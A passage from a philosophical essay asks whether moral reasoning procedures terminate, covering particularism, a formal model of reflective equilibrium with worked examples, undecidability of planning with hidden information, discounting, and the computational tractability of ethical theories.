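The bound also assumes that one of the candidates is right about every case, but moral particularists deny that any finite set of principles is. According to the particularist Jonathan Dancy, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, the fact that a driver has freely chosen his course is normally a reason to leave him in control. If he has freely chosen to drive into a crowd, that choice is no reason to leave him in control, and it may make his conduct worse.

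GenEth cannot represent such a reversal. Its clauses only set minimums, so a higher score for autonomy can never count against an act. The ethicists could replace the feature with "respect for the driver's innocent choices". A particularist will reply that somebody now has to judge which choices are innocent, and that the new feature will have its own exceptions.

No finite record of cases can settle this dispute. If the recorded verdicts don't contradict one another, some finite principle always fits them, since in the worst case it can list every case with its verdict. Such a list doesn't cover the next case, so particularists are right to find it unsatisfying. Their claim has to be about the infinitely many cases that could arise. If they are right, a learner who keeps revising her principle will keep meeting exceptions forever. If they are wrong, and she has a suitable method, the exceptions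 will eventually stop, but she will never be able to tell from the cases that they have.

Some programs handle cases without stating a principle. Anderson and Anderson mention a neural network by Marcello Guarini, which classifies acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or not, and a system by Bruce McLaren, which finds past cases relevant to a new problem in engineering ethics but leaves the judgement to people. McLaren's system follows the tradition of casuistry, which decides new cases by comparing them with settled ones. This process is certain to end if the store of old cases is finite and each comparison ends. Any program that gives verdicts is itself a finite set of instructions. A particularist who thinks that every finite rule fails therefore has to deny that a neural network might get every case right, though one who thinks that only *statable* principles fail can accept it.

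Designers can also stop assuming that one of the candidates is perfect. The learner then picks the candidate with the fewest errors and needs (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) cases, according to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. With 1,000 candidates and both tolerances at 0.05, that is 1,981 cases instead of 199. If the best candidate is wrong about 3% of those 1,981 cases, the designers can be 95% confident that it will be wrong about at most 8% of new cases drawn in the same way. Particularists can accept this result because it allows for exceptions that no principle captures, but they may still object to using the principle if the exceptions include the child in the road.

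## Do principles and judgements settle when each is revised to fit the other?

GenEth changes its principle to fit the ethicists' verdicts, and prompts them to reconsider a verdict only when no principle could fit them all. Many philosophers would revise verdicts more readily. If a simple principle explains almost everything a person believes about promises, she may reasonably give up the one judgement that contradicts it. But once both principles and judgements can change, each change may give her a reason for another, and it is no longer obvious that she will finish revising.

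Nelson Goodman described this kind of adjustment for rules of logical inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the result reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has revised her principles and judgements in light of each other until they fit. The judgements need not be about particular cases, since Rawls says people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*).

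Rawls did not claim that the process must end. He wrote that an equilibrium is not necessarily stable, because new cases or further thought about the principles may upset it. He also described an ideal equilibrium, in which a person has considered every relevant moral view and all the arguments for each, but he doubted that anybody could reach it. He asked whether such an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one and whether the starting point affects it, but declined to speculate about the answers.

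### A model with a fixed list of sentences

These questions are hard to answer without a precise definition of "fit". *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) defines it with a formula. The model starts from a finite pool of sentences on a topic, along with their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which others. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may contradict one another indirectly, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

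The model scores each combination of theory and commitments from 0 to 1 on three standards. In these formulas, n is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments, and equals 1 − (d/n)². To find d, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which the person has no view.
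- Systematicity rewards theories that derive much from few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)² for a theory with p principles and c sentences in its content, and 0 for an empty theory.
- Faithfulness measures how far the person has kept her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (f/n)², where f is the number she has dropped or reversed.

The total score is a weighted average of the three. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The person then revises her views as follows:

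```
repeat:
  choose the theory that scores best with the current commitments
  choose the commitments that score best with that theory
until neither step changes anything
```

### Why the revisions must end

Beisbart and colleagues prove that this procedure always stops. The pool is finite, so there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. If every change raises the total score, the person can never return to an earlier combination, which would have a lower score, so she must eventually run out of changes. Each search for the best option also ends because the list of options is finite, so the procedure is total.

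The proof depends on how the model handles ties. If the current option is among those with the best score, the person keeps it. Otherwise, she picks one of the best at random, and her score rises. Without this rule, the score would still never fall, but somebody who always switched to an equally good alternative could alternate between two tied theories forever.

A pool of three sentences is small enough to check by hand. Suppose Nora is thinking about these:

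1. Everyone must keep every promise (the strict rule).
2. Ana must help her friend move, as she promised.
3. Ben must go to the lunch he promised to attend, although he has just found an injured child who needs him.

The strict rule implies the other two sentences. Nora can accept, reject or suspend judgement on each sentence, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of commitments. Five of these combine the strict rule with a rejection of something it implies, so only the other 22 can serve as theories. There are 27 × 22 = 594 combinations of commitments and theory, and Nora can change her mind at most 593 times.

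In fact she changes it twice. She starts by accepting the strict rule and Ana's duty but rejecting Ben's, and her initial theory, which the model allows to be arbitrary, is just that Ana must help. With the weights above, the scores are:

| Stage | Theory | View of Ben's duty | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Ana must help | reject | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.844 |
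| New theory | strict rule | reject | 0.889 | 1 | 1 | 0.961 |
| New commitments | strict rule | accept | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.989 |

No other theory or set of commitments now improves the total, so Nora stops. She has removed the contradiction in her views by concluding that Ben must leave the child and go to lunch.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights. If account and faithfulness exchange weights, Nora still adopts the strict rule but keeps all her initial commitments, because reversing one would lower her score for faithfulness more than it raised her score for account. She stops while accepting both that everyone must keep every promise and that Ben need not keep his. The procedure halts at the highest score available to her, but few people would call the result an equilibrium.

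### A revision rule that never ends

The proof needs a single score that every change raises. Suppose Nora rejects fixed weights as arbitrary, and instead moves to a new position whenever it does better on at least two of the three standards. She is considering three positions on promises, each consisting of a theory and commitments, and scores them from 1 to 3:

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
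| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep promises, with a long list of exceptions | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep every promise | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Keep promises unless somebody would suffer serious harm | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If she starts with the long list, she moves to the exception for serious harm, which is more systematic and more faithful to her initial views. She then moves to the strict rule, which does better on account and systematicity. The long list does better than the strict rule on account and faithfulness, so she returns to it and repeats the cycle forever. She has only three positions and each move is an improvement by her rule, so having finitely many options does not guarantee that she stops.

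Any fixed weights would prevent this cycle, because Nora would change position only when the total rose. Equal weights, for example, give all three positions the same total, so she would stay where she started. Programmers use the same kind of rising or falling quantity to prove that loops end. Nora could also keep a record and stop when a position recurs, but each of the three loses to one of the others, so she would have no reason under her rule to stop at one rather than another.

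Nobody has shown that people's moral thinking raises a single score. A 2013 forum comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, questions the phrase "*the* reflective equilibrium" because a person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or none, if her conclusions keep changing as she returns to old arguments. The theorem about the model does not rule this out, because a person who revises her views piecemeal may follow something closer to Nora's two-out-of-three rule.

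### How good are the stopping points?

Nora changes her theory and her commitments in turn, so she might stop at a position that is not the best available. Reaching a better one may require changing both at once, because either change alone may lower her score. Beisbart and colleagues therefore distinguish a fixed point, where the procedure stops, from a global optimum, which has the highest score of any combination of theory and commitments. They call a global optimum a full equilibrium if its theory implies all of its commitments and nothing else. Nora's first result is a full equilibrium.

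Their own simulations were encouraging. In 500 runs on a pool of seven sentences with random initial commitments, the procedure reached a global optimum 95% of the time, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria (about 71% of all runs). In another 500 runs, with four illustrative sets of initial commitments and random weights, it reached a global optimum 88% of the time, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria (about 57% of all runs).

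A much larger test gave weaker results. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, used pools of six to nine sentences, not counting negations. For each pool size they generated 50 random patterns of implication and 20 sets of initial commitments, and tried 36 combinations of weights. They compared the original model with three variants, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. When a tie allowed several continuations, they followed each one.

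In the original model, 76% of the fixed points were global optima, but only about 9% were full equilibria. The commitments were consistent at about 73% of the fixed points; at the rest, the procedure stopped with views that could not all be true. The weights probably explain part of the difference from the earlier results, since Freivogel and Cacean averaged over many combinations, including some that strongly favour initial commitments. They warn against drawing general conclusions about the model's performance from these averages.

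Freivogel and Cacean interrupted any run that produced more than 400 branches or took more than 100 steps, which left 2,765 set-ups, or about 0.5%, without a result. The proof guarantees that each branch would have ended, so these interruptions are not evidence that the procedure can run forever. The researchers stopped the runs because waiting for every branch would have taken too long.

One variant, which uses d/n, f/n and (p − 1)/c in the formulas without squaring them, has a stronger guarantee. Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has more weight than faithfulness in this variant, the theory and the commitments match exactly at every fixed point. Where they differ, the person always gains more in account than she loses in faithfulness by bringing one commitment into line with the theory. A designer who gives account more weight can therefore guarantee that the procedure halts and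 that it ends with a theory that fits the commitments. If faithfulness has more weight, the person never gives up an initial commitment, even if her initial commitments contradict one another. The proof does not apply to the original formulas, where the effect of one change depends on how many other mismatches there are.

### Do different people end up in the same place?

Even one person can reach different equilibria from the same starting point. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, two incompatible principles each explain part of the initial commitments equally well. The procedure breaks the tie at random, and the choice determines which principle the person accepts in the end. Such ties are common. In Freivogel and Cacean's simulations, 58% of the set-ups had more than one global optimum.

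People who start from different commitments have even less reason to expect agreement. In simulations of the original model with seven sentences, pairs of people accepted the same implications between sentences but started from different random commitments. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach exactly one full equilibrium, but only 648 of these pairs (27%) reached the same one.

Revision did bring people closer, though. Two sets of commitments are compatible if somebody could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people could reach a full equilibrium, only 7% of the initial sets were compatible, compared with 31% of the resulting equilibria. Further simulations tried every possible starting point in 30 random patterns of implication. In the median pattern, 870 starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria. Critics who say that reflective equilibrium can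 justify anything are therefore wrong if they mean that every starting point leads to a different equilibrium. But they have a point about single sentences, because in all 30 patterns each sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and rejected in another.

Letting people influence one another may not bring them to agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a whole community instead, in which each person is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how its members deliberate, so halting for each person does not imply agreement between people.

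### When the best fit is hard to find

The original model halts, but each step requires an enormous search. Freivogel and Cacean mention a 25-sentence reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem. To revise the commitments, the procedure has to compare 3²⁵ possibilities, or about 850 billion. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 14 minutes for one step. With 50 sentences, it would need about 23 million years.

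A person can instead change her view of at most one sentence per step, which is closer to how people revise their opinions. With 25 sentences, she then compares only 51 possibilities, including no change. Every change still raises the score, so the procedure still ends, but it more often stops at a position that only a larger change could improve. With the original formulas, the share of fixed points that were global optima fell from 76% to 33%, and the share that were full equilibria fell from 9% to 5%.

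Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt found a similar difficulty in 1998, in a theory that treats coherence as constraint satisfaction. The theory has a set of elements, such as beliefs or principles, and constraints between pairs of them. A positive constraint holds between elements that support each other and is satisfied if a person accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint holds between elements that conflict and is satisfied if she accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent view satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

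There are 2ⁿ ways to accept or reject n elements, so a most coherent view always exists, and a program can find it by trying every combination. The problem is therefore decidable, but Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that it is NP-hard, so it is probably intractable.

One of the approximation algorithms they discuss is guaranteed to find a view with at least about 88% of the greatest possible weight. But a nearly optimal view may be very different, morally, from the best one. Two views about Nora's sentences could have almost the same weight even though Ben should help the child on one view and go to lunch on the other.

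Beisbart and colleagues object that Thagard's account does not distinguish commitments from theories, a distinction they consider essential to reflective equilibrium. This omission affects how well his account represents the method, but their own model shares its practical problem that the search for the best position quickly becomes too long.

### New cases reopen the question

The proof that Nora stops assumes that her pool of sentences never grows. In real life, a friend might raise two more sentences after she has finished:

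4. Carla must stay for the tea she promised to have with her aunt, although her neighbour is trapped in a burning house.
5. Everyone must help a person in serious danger, even if this means breaking a promise (the danger rule).

The strict rule implies that Carla must stay. The danger rule implies that neither Carla nor Ben has to keep their promise, so the two rules are incompatible. Suppose Nora rejects Carla's duty and accepts the danger rule. With the same weights as before, what happens next depends on where she restarts.

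If she goes back to her original commitments and adds the two new ones, she ends with the danger rule as her theory and concludes that Ben should help the child. She also no longer has a view on whether Ana must help her friend, because the danger rule does not settle it and the weights favour a theory with one principle. But if she starts from the commitments she reached in the first round, she keeps the strict rule, gives up the danger rule, and concludes that Carla, too, must keep her promise.

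Both versions of the second round end, but more rounds can follow. Suppose Nora restarts from her original commitments each time. If five more promises like Ana's come up, and she thinks people must keep them, she adopts the strict rule again. Enough further emergencies would return her to the danger rule. Somebody who kept adding cases on alternate sides could make her switch theories forever, although every round halted. The scores do not prevent this because they depend on the pool and the initial commitments, so even after a higher score in one round, she can return to an old theory in the next.

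Beisbart and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they fix the pool and the implications from the beginning. They also suggest that the model could represent the background theories that many philosophers want a reasoner to take into account, such as a theory of what persons are. The process still ends if these theories are fixed. If people can also revise them or invent new ones, the proof again covers only one round and does not show whether inquiry with no final list of arguments ever settles.

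A person may also have no further arguments to consider and still be wrong. Nora's first result was a full equilibrium with the highest score available, and it implied that Ben should leave an injured child. A defender of the method can reply that she should have been more confident about the child than about the strict rule. The model could represent this by weighting some commitments more heavily, which Beisbart and colleagues consider a straightforward extension. With enough weight on her judgement about Ben, she would give up the strict rule instead.

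This helps only if the commitments she is most confident in deserve that confidence. Somebody who starts out certain that the suffering of foreigners does not matter can give that commitment the greatest weight, find a simple principle that implies it, and remove every judgement that conflicts with it. The score rises at each step and the procedure halts. To criticise the result, we need a reason to distrust the initial commitment, and the formula cannot provide one because it gives a higher score for keeping that commitment.

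## Does weighing consequences come to an end?

Someone who is certain that the suffering of foreigners does not matter can make all her views fit together, but a critic can still point to what happens to foreigners when she acts on those views. Consequentialists judge everything by its effects. In the simplest version of consequentialism, an act is right if no alternative would have better results. Other versions apply the same test to rules. Both kinds require adding up effects, and those effects have further effects.

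The effects of an act continue with no natural end point, so a machine that must count all of them before acting may compute forever. If Ana drives her friend's furniture across town, she helps her friend and delays the car behind her. The delay may change whom that driver meets, and eventually who is born. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser raised this difficulty for machines in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), and Wendell Wallach and Allen returned to it in their book *Moral Machines* (2009).

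A more hopeful article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes consequentialism as inherently algorithmic and predicts that machines will calculate utility more reliably than people do. This is plausible for the addition. A program given ten acts, a finite list of effects for each and a number for every effect will add the numbers and halt, but whoever supplied the lists has already decided which effects to leave out.

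### Hidden facts and no time limit

A calculation about an endless future can still finish. Planners often model decisions as a Markov decision process with finitely many states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. In a moral version, the reward is the good done in that step. If the agent always sees which state it is in, knowing the past doesn't improve its predictions, and for the usual goals it loses nothing by choosing one fixed action for each state. With five states and three actions, there are only 3⁵ = 243 such policies, and a program can evaluate each by solving equations, even if the process never stops.

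In a partially observable process, however, the agent gets only clues about the current state, as when a doctor sees a patient's symptoms but not the infection itself. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that planning then becomes undecidable if there is no limit on time. No algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether some plan reaches a given chance of success. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) gives the intuitive reason that the best choice may depend on the agent's entire record of observations, which can grow without end.

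A puzzle by the mathematician Emil Post helps show why no algorithm can do it. Each kind of tile has a string of digits from 1 to 9 on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player lays tiles in a row, using each kind as often as she likes, and wins if the top and bottom rows read the same. For example, a tile with 1 above 12, followed by a tile with 21 above 1, gives 121 in both rows. Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can tell, for every set of tiles, whether the player can win.

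We can turn any such puzzle into a planning problem. Suppose an engineer must save a town from a flood by pressing buttons on a dam that has one button for each kind of tile. She must press at least one, and she sees nothing until she stops.

1. The dam contains hidden switches that start in the "off" position. If the tile's top string is 21, pressing its button leaves a "top" switch on with probability 0.21 if it was off, and 0.22 if it was on.
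2. If the chance that the switch was on used to be p, it is now 0.21 + 0.01p. This puts the digits 21 in front of the digits of p. After any series of presses, p is therefore a decimal that spells out the top row of the tiles.
3. "Bottom" switches work in the same way with the bottom strings. Call their chance of being on q. The player wins the puzzle exactly when p = q.
4. The engineer doesn't know which of three dams she has. With probability ½, it has one switch of each type, and the town survives if both are on. With probability ¼, it has two top switches, and the town survives unless both are on. With probability ¼, it has two bottom switches, and again the town survives unless both are on.
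5. If the switches change independently, the town's chance of survival is ½pq + ¼(1 − p²) + ¼(1 − q²), which equals ½ − ¼(p − q)².

Some plan therefore gives the town a chance of at least ½ if and only if the player can win. An algorithm that answered every planning question of this kind would also solve every tile puzzle.

The difficulty arises even though the engineer's world has only twelve hidden states (three dams with four switch positions each). Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, studied a closely related question, whether any string of symbols gives a randomly moving machine more than a certain chance of accepting it. He showed that this is undecidable even for one fixed machine with 11 states, when only the starting probabilities vary.

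The engineer can calculate the town's chance for any particular series of presses. She can try all series of length 1, then length 2, and so on, and she will eventually find one that reaches ½ if one exists. If none exists, she will go on forever, like the legislator searching her code for conflicts.

A deadline removes the problem because it leaves only finitely many plans to check. If the dam has two buttons and the flood arrives after ten presses, there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible series of presses. An agent that receives clues along the way needs a plan that covers every possible sequence of clues, but there are still finitely many such plans. With two actions, two possible clues and three steps, there are seven points where the agent might have to choose, so there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) find the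 same contrast in a harder setting, where an adversary can also influence the probabilities. With partial observation, planning is decidable for a fixed number of steps, but undecidable for the total or long-run average reward over an endless future.

A fixed horizon leaves out later harms that matter morally. For example, a planner who looks exactly fifty years ahead gives no weight to nuclear waste that starts leaking in year 51.

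### What discounting buys

Planners can instead let the future fade gradually. They choose a discount factor between 0 and 1, count the first step's reward in full, and multiply each later reward by the factor once for every step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.95 and each reward is between 0 and 1. Everything after the first n steps is then worth at most

0.95ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ + … = 0.95ⁿ / (1 − 0.95) = 20 × 0.95ⁿ.

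For n = 103 this is slightly more than 0.1, and for n = 104 it is about 0.096. The planner can therefore stop after step 104 and miss less than 0.1 from a total that could be as high as 20. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) gives the general result that a long enough finite horizon produces an answer within any chosen error of the infinite-horizon answer.

Exact comparisons can still run forever. Suppose a hospital will start a programme only if the discounted value of its best plan is greater than 12. Looking further ahead narrows the range in which that value can lie, but if the value is exactly 12, the range always includes 12 and the comparison never ends. Madani and colleagues proved that such threshold questions are undecidable even with discounting. Their claim that approximation is undecidable covers only undiscounted goals, so it is consistent with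 the calculation above. Latha and colleagues add that the question is semi-decidable, because looking far enough ahead will confirm any value above 12. The hospital can make sure its calculation ends by accepting "too close to call" as an answer once the possible error is below 0.1.

But discounting people's welfare is a contested moral premise. With one step per year, a factor of 0.95 makes one person's welfare today count as much as the same welfare for about 169 people a century from now. Over five centuries, the number is more than 130 billion. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible. Defenders reply that without it, the present generation might have to sacrifice nearly everything for the far more numerous people still to come. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes consequentialism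 as having many "free variables" whose values are the subject of conflicting intuitions, and the discount factor fits this description well.

In this case, halting is guaranteed only if future welfare counts for less than present welfare, which is an ethical assumption. With the same rewards and tolerance, a discount factor of 0.99 requires 688 steps and a factor of 0.999 requires 9,206. If future welfare counts in full, no number of steps is enough. A designer who chooses 0.95 because the program then finishes sooner is basing the weight given to future people's welfare on computing time.

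A factual assumption can sometimes replace discounting. Suppose that every year there is a 0.1% chance that everything of value ends for good. Welfare t years from now has a 0.999ᵗ chance of existing, so a planner who values all generations equally gets the same sum as one who discounts by a factor of 0.999 a year, and can stop after 9,206 years. This holds only if the risk never falls below 0.1%. If people could keep reducing it towards zero, the planner might again have no point at which it is safe to stop.

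*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* argues that robots and software that run for a long time typically have no reasonable interpretation of discounts or limit on the horizon, and recommends using the long-run average reward instead. For ethics this measure has a serious flaw, because no finite period affects an average over an endless future. A century of misery followed by contentment forever scores the same as contentment from the start. When some facts are hidden, using the average also brings back the undecidability that discounting was meant to avoid.

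### Calculations that end too late

The 104-step calculation is certain to halt, but that doesn't make it practical. With two actions and two possible clues at each step, a complete plan must specify a choice for about 2 × 10³¹ possible histories. The survey in which Stenseke compared moral choice to a salad bar is the most detailed study of the difference between halting eventually and halting soon enough to be useful.

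Stenseke restates problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics as precisely defined computing tasks, and asks how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. He mostly requires the best answer rather than a good one, and judges each task by its hardest inputs. He also assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture which implies that no polynomial-time procedure solves any NP-hard problem.

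For consequentialism, he starts with an imaginary oracle that instantly gives the value of any act. Choosing the best of n separate acts then takes n questions. But acts can interact, and their order can matter. For example, warning the tenants before cutting off a building's power is better than warning them afterwards. The table applies his two counts to small numbers of options, assuming each possibility takes one second.

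| Options | Combinations | Time | Ordered plans | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 15 seconds | 64 | about a minute |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes | 9,864,100 | 114 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years | about 7 × 10³² | about 2 × 10²⁵ years |

Without the oracle, the agent must also predict what each act will cause. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each link. Stenseke draws one for the trolley problem with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether anyone pulls the lever. Eight variables have only 256 combinations, but finding exact probabilities in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, and planning with hidden facts and a fixed horizon is PSPACE-complete.

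Following rules can take much less computation than weighing consequences. Stenseke cites work by Felix Lindner and colleagues on checking whether a plan is permissible. Under a deontological principle about acts, the check takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, whereas under utilitarianism it is PSPACE-complete. The deontologist tests each act in the plan, but the utilitarian has to know whether any other plan would have done more good.

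This advantage shrinks when the rules themselves refer to effects. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" is largely a matter of avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways, and has to predict them. Rules that depend on what everybody could accept, as in some social-contract theories, raise a different problem. If acceptable arrangements are those from which nobody gains by departing alone, finding the one that is best for the worst-off person is NP-hard. (The logics of obligation have costs of their own.)

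For virtue ethics, Stenseke studies one ability a virtuous agent needs, learning from experience. Training can make later decisions quick, but the training itself may be hard. Suppose a learner judges acts by giving each morally relevant feature a weight and adding up the weights. If some set of weights fits all her cases, a program can find one in polynomial time, but if none does, finding the set with the fewest errors is NP-hard.

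A learner who assumes nothing about the world also has no reason to expect success. Stenseke illustrates this with forecasts for three days, each of which may be sunny or rainy. Averaged over all eight possible sequences, every forecasting method gets half the days wrong. The same holds for judging three new acts, each of which may be right or wrong.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke concludes "firmly" that perfect machines are impossible. This is reasonable if a perfect machine must give the best answer to every problem of these general kinds in a feasible time. The undecidable problems rule out such a machine without relying on any unproven conjecture. The NP-hard problems also rule it out if P ≠ NP, because a machine could solve them correctly but not always in a feasible time. None of these results implies that a machine will go wrong in any particular case, or that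 a person would do better.

Typical cases can also be easy even when the worst case is hard, because many problems have a structure that a program can exploit. If each variable in a Bayesian network depends only on the one before it, a program can find the probability of the last in about n·v² steps, where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. For a hundred yes-or-no variables, that is about 400 steps. A charity may have a thousand possible projects, of which only ten affect one another. If it can afford them all, it can compare the 1,024 combinations of those ten and judge the other 990 one at a time.

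Often an agent doesn't need the best plan either. The method in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* examines a finite part of an endless planning problem and calculates a value that the best plan is sure to reach or exceed. If the method shows that the engineer can give the town a 49.9% chance, she has good reason to stop looking, because no plan can give it more than 50%. An agent can also use an anytime algorithm, which keeps its best answer so far ready for use.

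Approximation can be as hard as the original problem, though. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where children may get into mischief whenever nobody is watching them. The general problem of dividing attention this way is called the restless bandit problem. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that even telling whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard. A fast method that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best reward, even a millionth, would secure a positive reward exactly when the best reward is positive, and so would solve that hard problem quickly.

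Approximating probabilities in arbitrary Bayesian networks is also NP-hard. One known method works in polynomial time if the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values near zero. That restriction may be acceptable for planning a bus timetable, but a moral planner has to include risks such as a dam failure, whose probability on any given day is near zero. For partially observable planning, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers agents that react only to their latest observation. An efficient method that always came close to the best policy of this kind would imply that P = NP. If the goal is the long-run average, no algorithm, even a slow one, approximates the best value in every case.

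Even where a good approximation exists, somebody has to judge how much loss is acceptable. A plan might be mathematically guaranteed to save half as many people as the best plan, but few people would accept it if another day of calculation would produce a better one.

Many consequentialists have a more basic reply. As Stenseke notes, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard of right action and did not insist that people calculate with it. An act can be the best one available even if no procedure identifies it in time, just as there can be a shortest route through a hundred cities even if nobody finds it. An agent might do more good by following simple rules than by trying to calculate. This reply defends the theory, but the agent still needs a procedure, and the claim that her simple rules produce good results by that standard is itself a claim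 about consequences.

### Should a moral theory be easy enough to follow?

Stenseke bases his Moral Tractability Thesis on these limits. It holds that tractability constrains moral behaviour, problem-solving and cognition. He counts as tractable both problems solvable in polynomial time and problems like the charity's, where the number of steps grows explosively only with one part of the input, as long as that part stays small.

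As a claim about psychology, the thesis implies that researchers should distrust any model in which people solve intractable problems in their heads. Stenseke mentions an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other judgements. He cautions that this doesn't prove that utilitarianism as a theory requires more computation.

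The thesis also implies that a moral theory meant to guide action should pose problems that are tractable for the agents who follow it, and Stenseke suggests revising any theory that doesn't. He thinks this standard could also help us assign blame. We could excuse a nurse for missing the best of a billion ways to allocate beds, since nobody could work that out, but not for failing to check whether a bed is free.

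The standard is reasonable for advice, since advice that nobody can follow in time is useless. It doesn't help us choose among tractable theories, because "forbid everything" is as tractable as a theory can be. It also makes what morality requires depend on the agent's resources. If the hospital buys a computer that can compare a billion allocations in a second, it may acquire a duty to find the best one, although the nurse never had that duty.

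## Can moral inquiry succeed without ever stopping?

Moral inquiry could succeed without ever ending if the people who carry it on eventually settle on the right answers and stop changing their minds. A nurse allocating beds needs an answer by tonight, but people who ask whether animals have rights, or what we owe to future generations, can often wait longer. Philosophers have argued about some of these questions for more than two thousand years and may never stop.

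Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, takes this possibility seriously. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as a slow, general method for questions that people have no other way to answer. From the outside it looks like an endless debate in which every argument meets a counterargument. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws, but Dai suggests there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical question.

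This does not imply that any debate goes on forever. Suppose the first question on a list takes one round to settle, the second takes two, and so on. Every debate ends, but a chairman who limits each one to a million rounds will cut off every debate after the millionth question. Dai's other comparison goes further, because it allows for an inquiry that never ends.

### A machine that can edit its answers

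He compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) starts from machines that can add symbols to the end of their output but never change what is already there. A General Turing Machine can also go back and overwrite a symbol, or delete the last one, and it may run forever. Its output converges if every finite beginning of it eventually stops changing. Schmidhuber calls a yes-or-no question "weakly decidable" if such a machine can answer it in the limit, in the sense that Gold and Putnam defined.

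A machine that can revise its answers can do much more than one that can't. Asked whether a program halts, it can start with "no" and switch to "yes" if the program stops, as the legislator does when she searches her moral code for conflicts. It ends up with the right answer for every program. Chernov and Schmidhuber cite a result that, for functions on whole numbers, machines that work in the limit can compute exactly what an ordinary machine could compute with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question.

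However, nobody can be sure when to read the answer. If an alarm always rang eventually, but only once the answer on the tape was final, we could start the machine on any program, wait for the alarm and read the answer. That would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can provide such an alarm for every program. For the same reason, no computable formula gives a safe waiting time in every case. If we trust any answer that has lasted a thousand years, we will sometimes trust one that is about to change.

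Observers sometimes know that an answer is final. Once the legislator has switched to "conflict", for example, she has no further change to make. A comment on Dai's earlier post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) mentions the philosopher Kevin Kelly's proposal that inquirers should change their minds as few times as possible on the way to the truth. Inquirers who followed this advice would avoid some reversals, but they would not know which reversal was the last unless they had reached a known limit on the number of changes.

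Perhaps a second inquirer could watch the first and work out whether the first will ever settle. Schmidhuber proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, even if the watcher may revise its own answer forever. Suppose there were such a watcher, whose answers always settled on the truth. We could then write this program:

```
keep running the watcher on the question "will this program's output converge?"
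whenever its current answer is "yes", change the output
whenever its current answer is "no", leave the output alone
```

If the watcher settles on "yes", the output keeps changing forever, and if it settles on "no", the output stops changing, so its final answer is wrong either way.

Somebody could still prove that a particular inquiry converges, but nobody has done so for moral philosophy. It is hard to see how to begin, because philosophers have never written down the rules they follow. In Dai's model, people propose and evaluate arguments, and the arguments they consider change them internally, which affects what they later propose and how they evaluate it. Observers cannot see these changes, so Dai doubts that a program trained to imitate philosophers' visible behaviour would reach the same conclusions in the long run.

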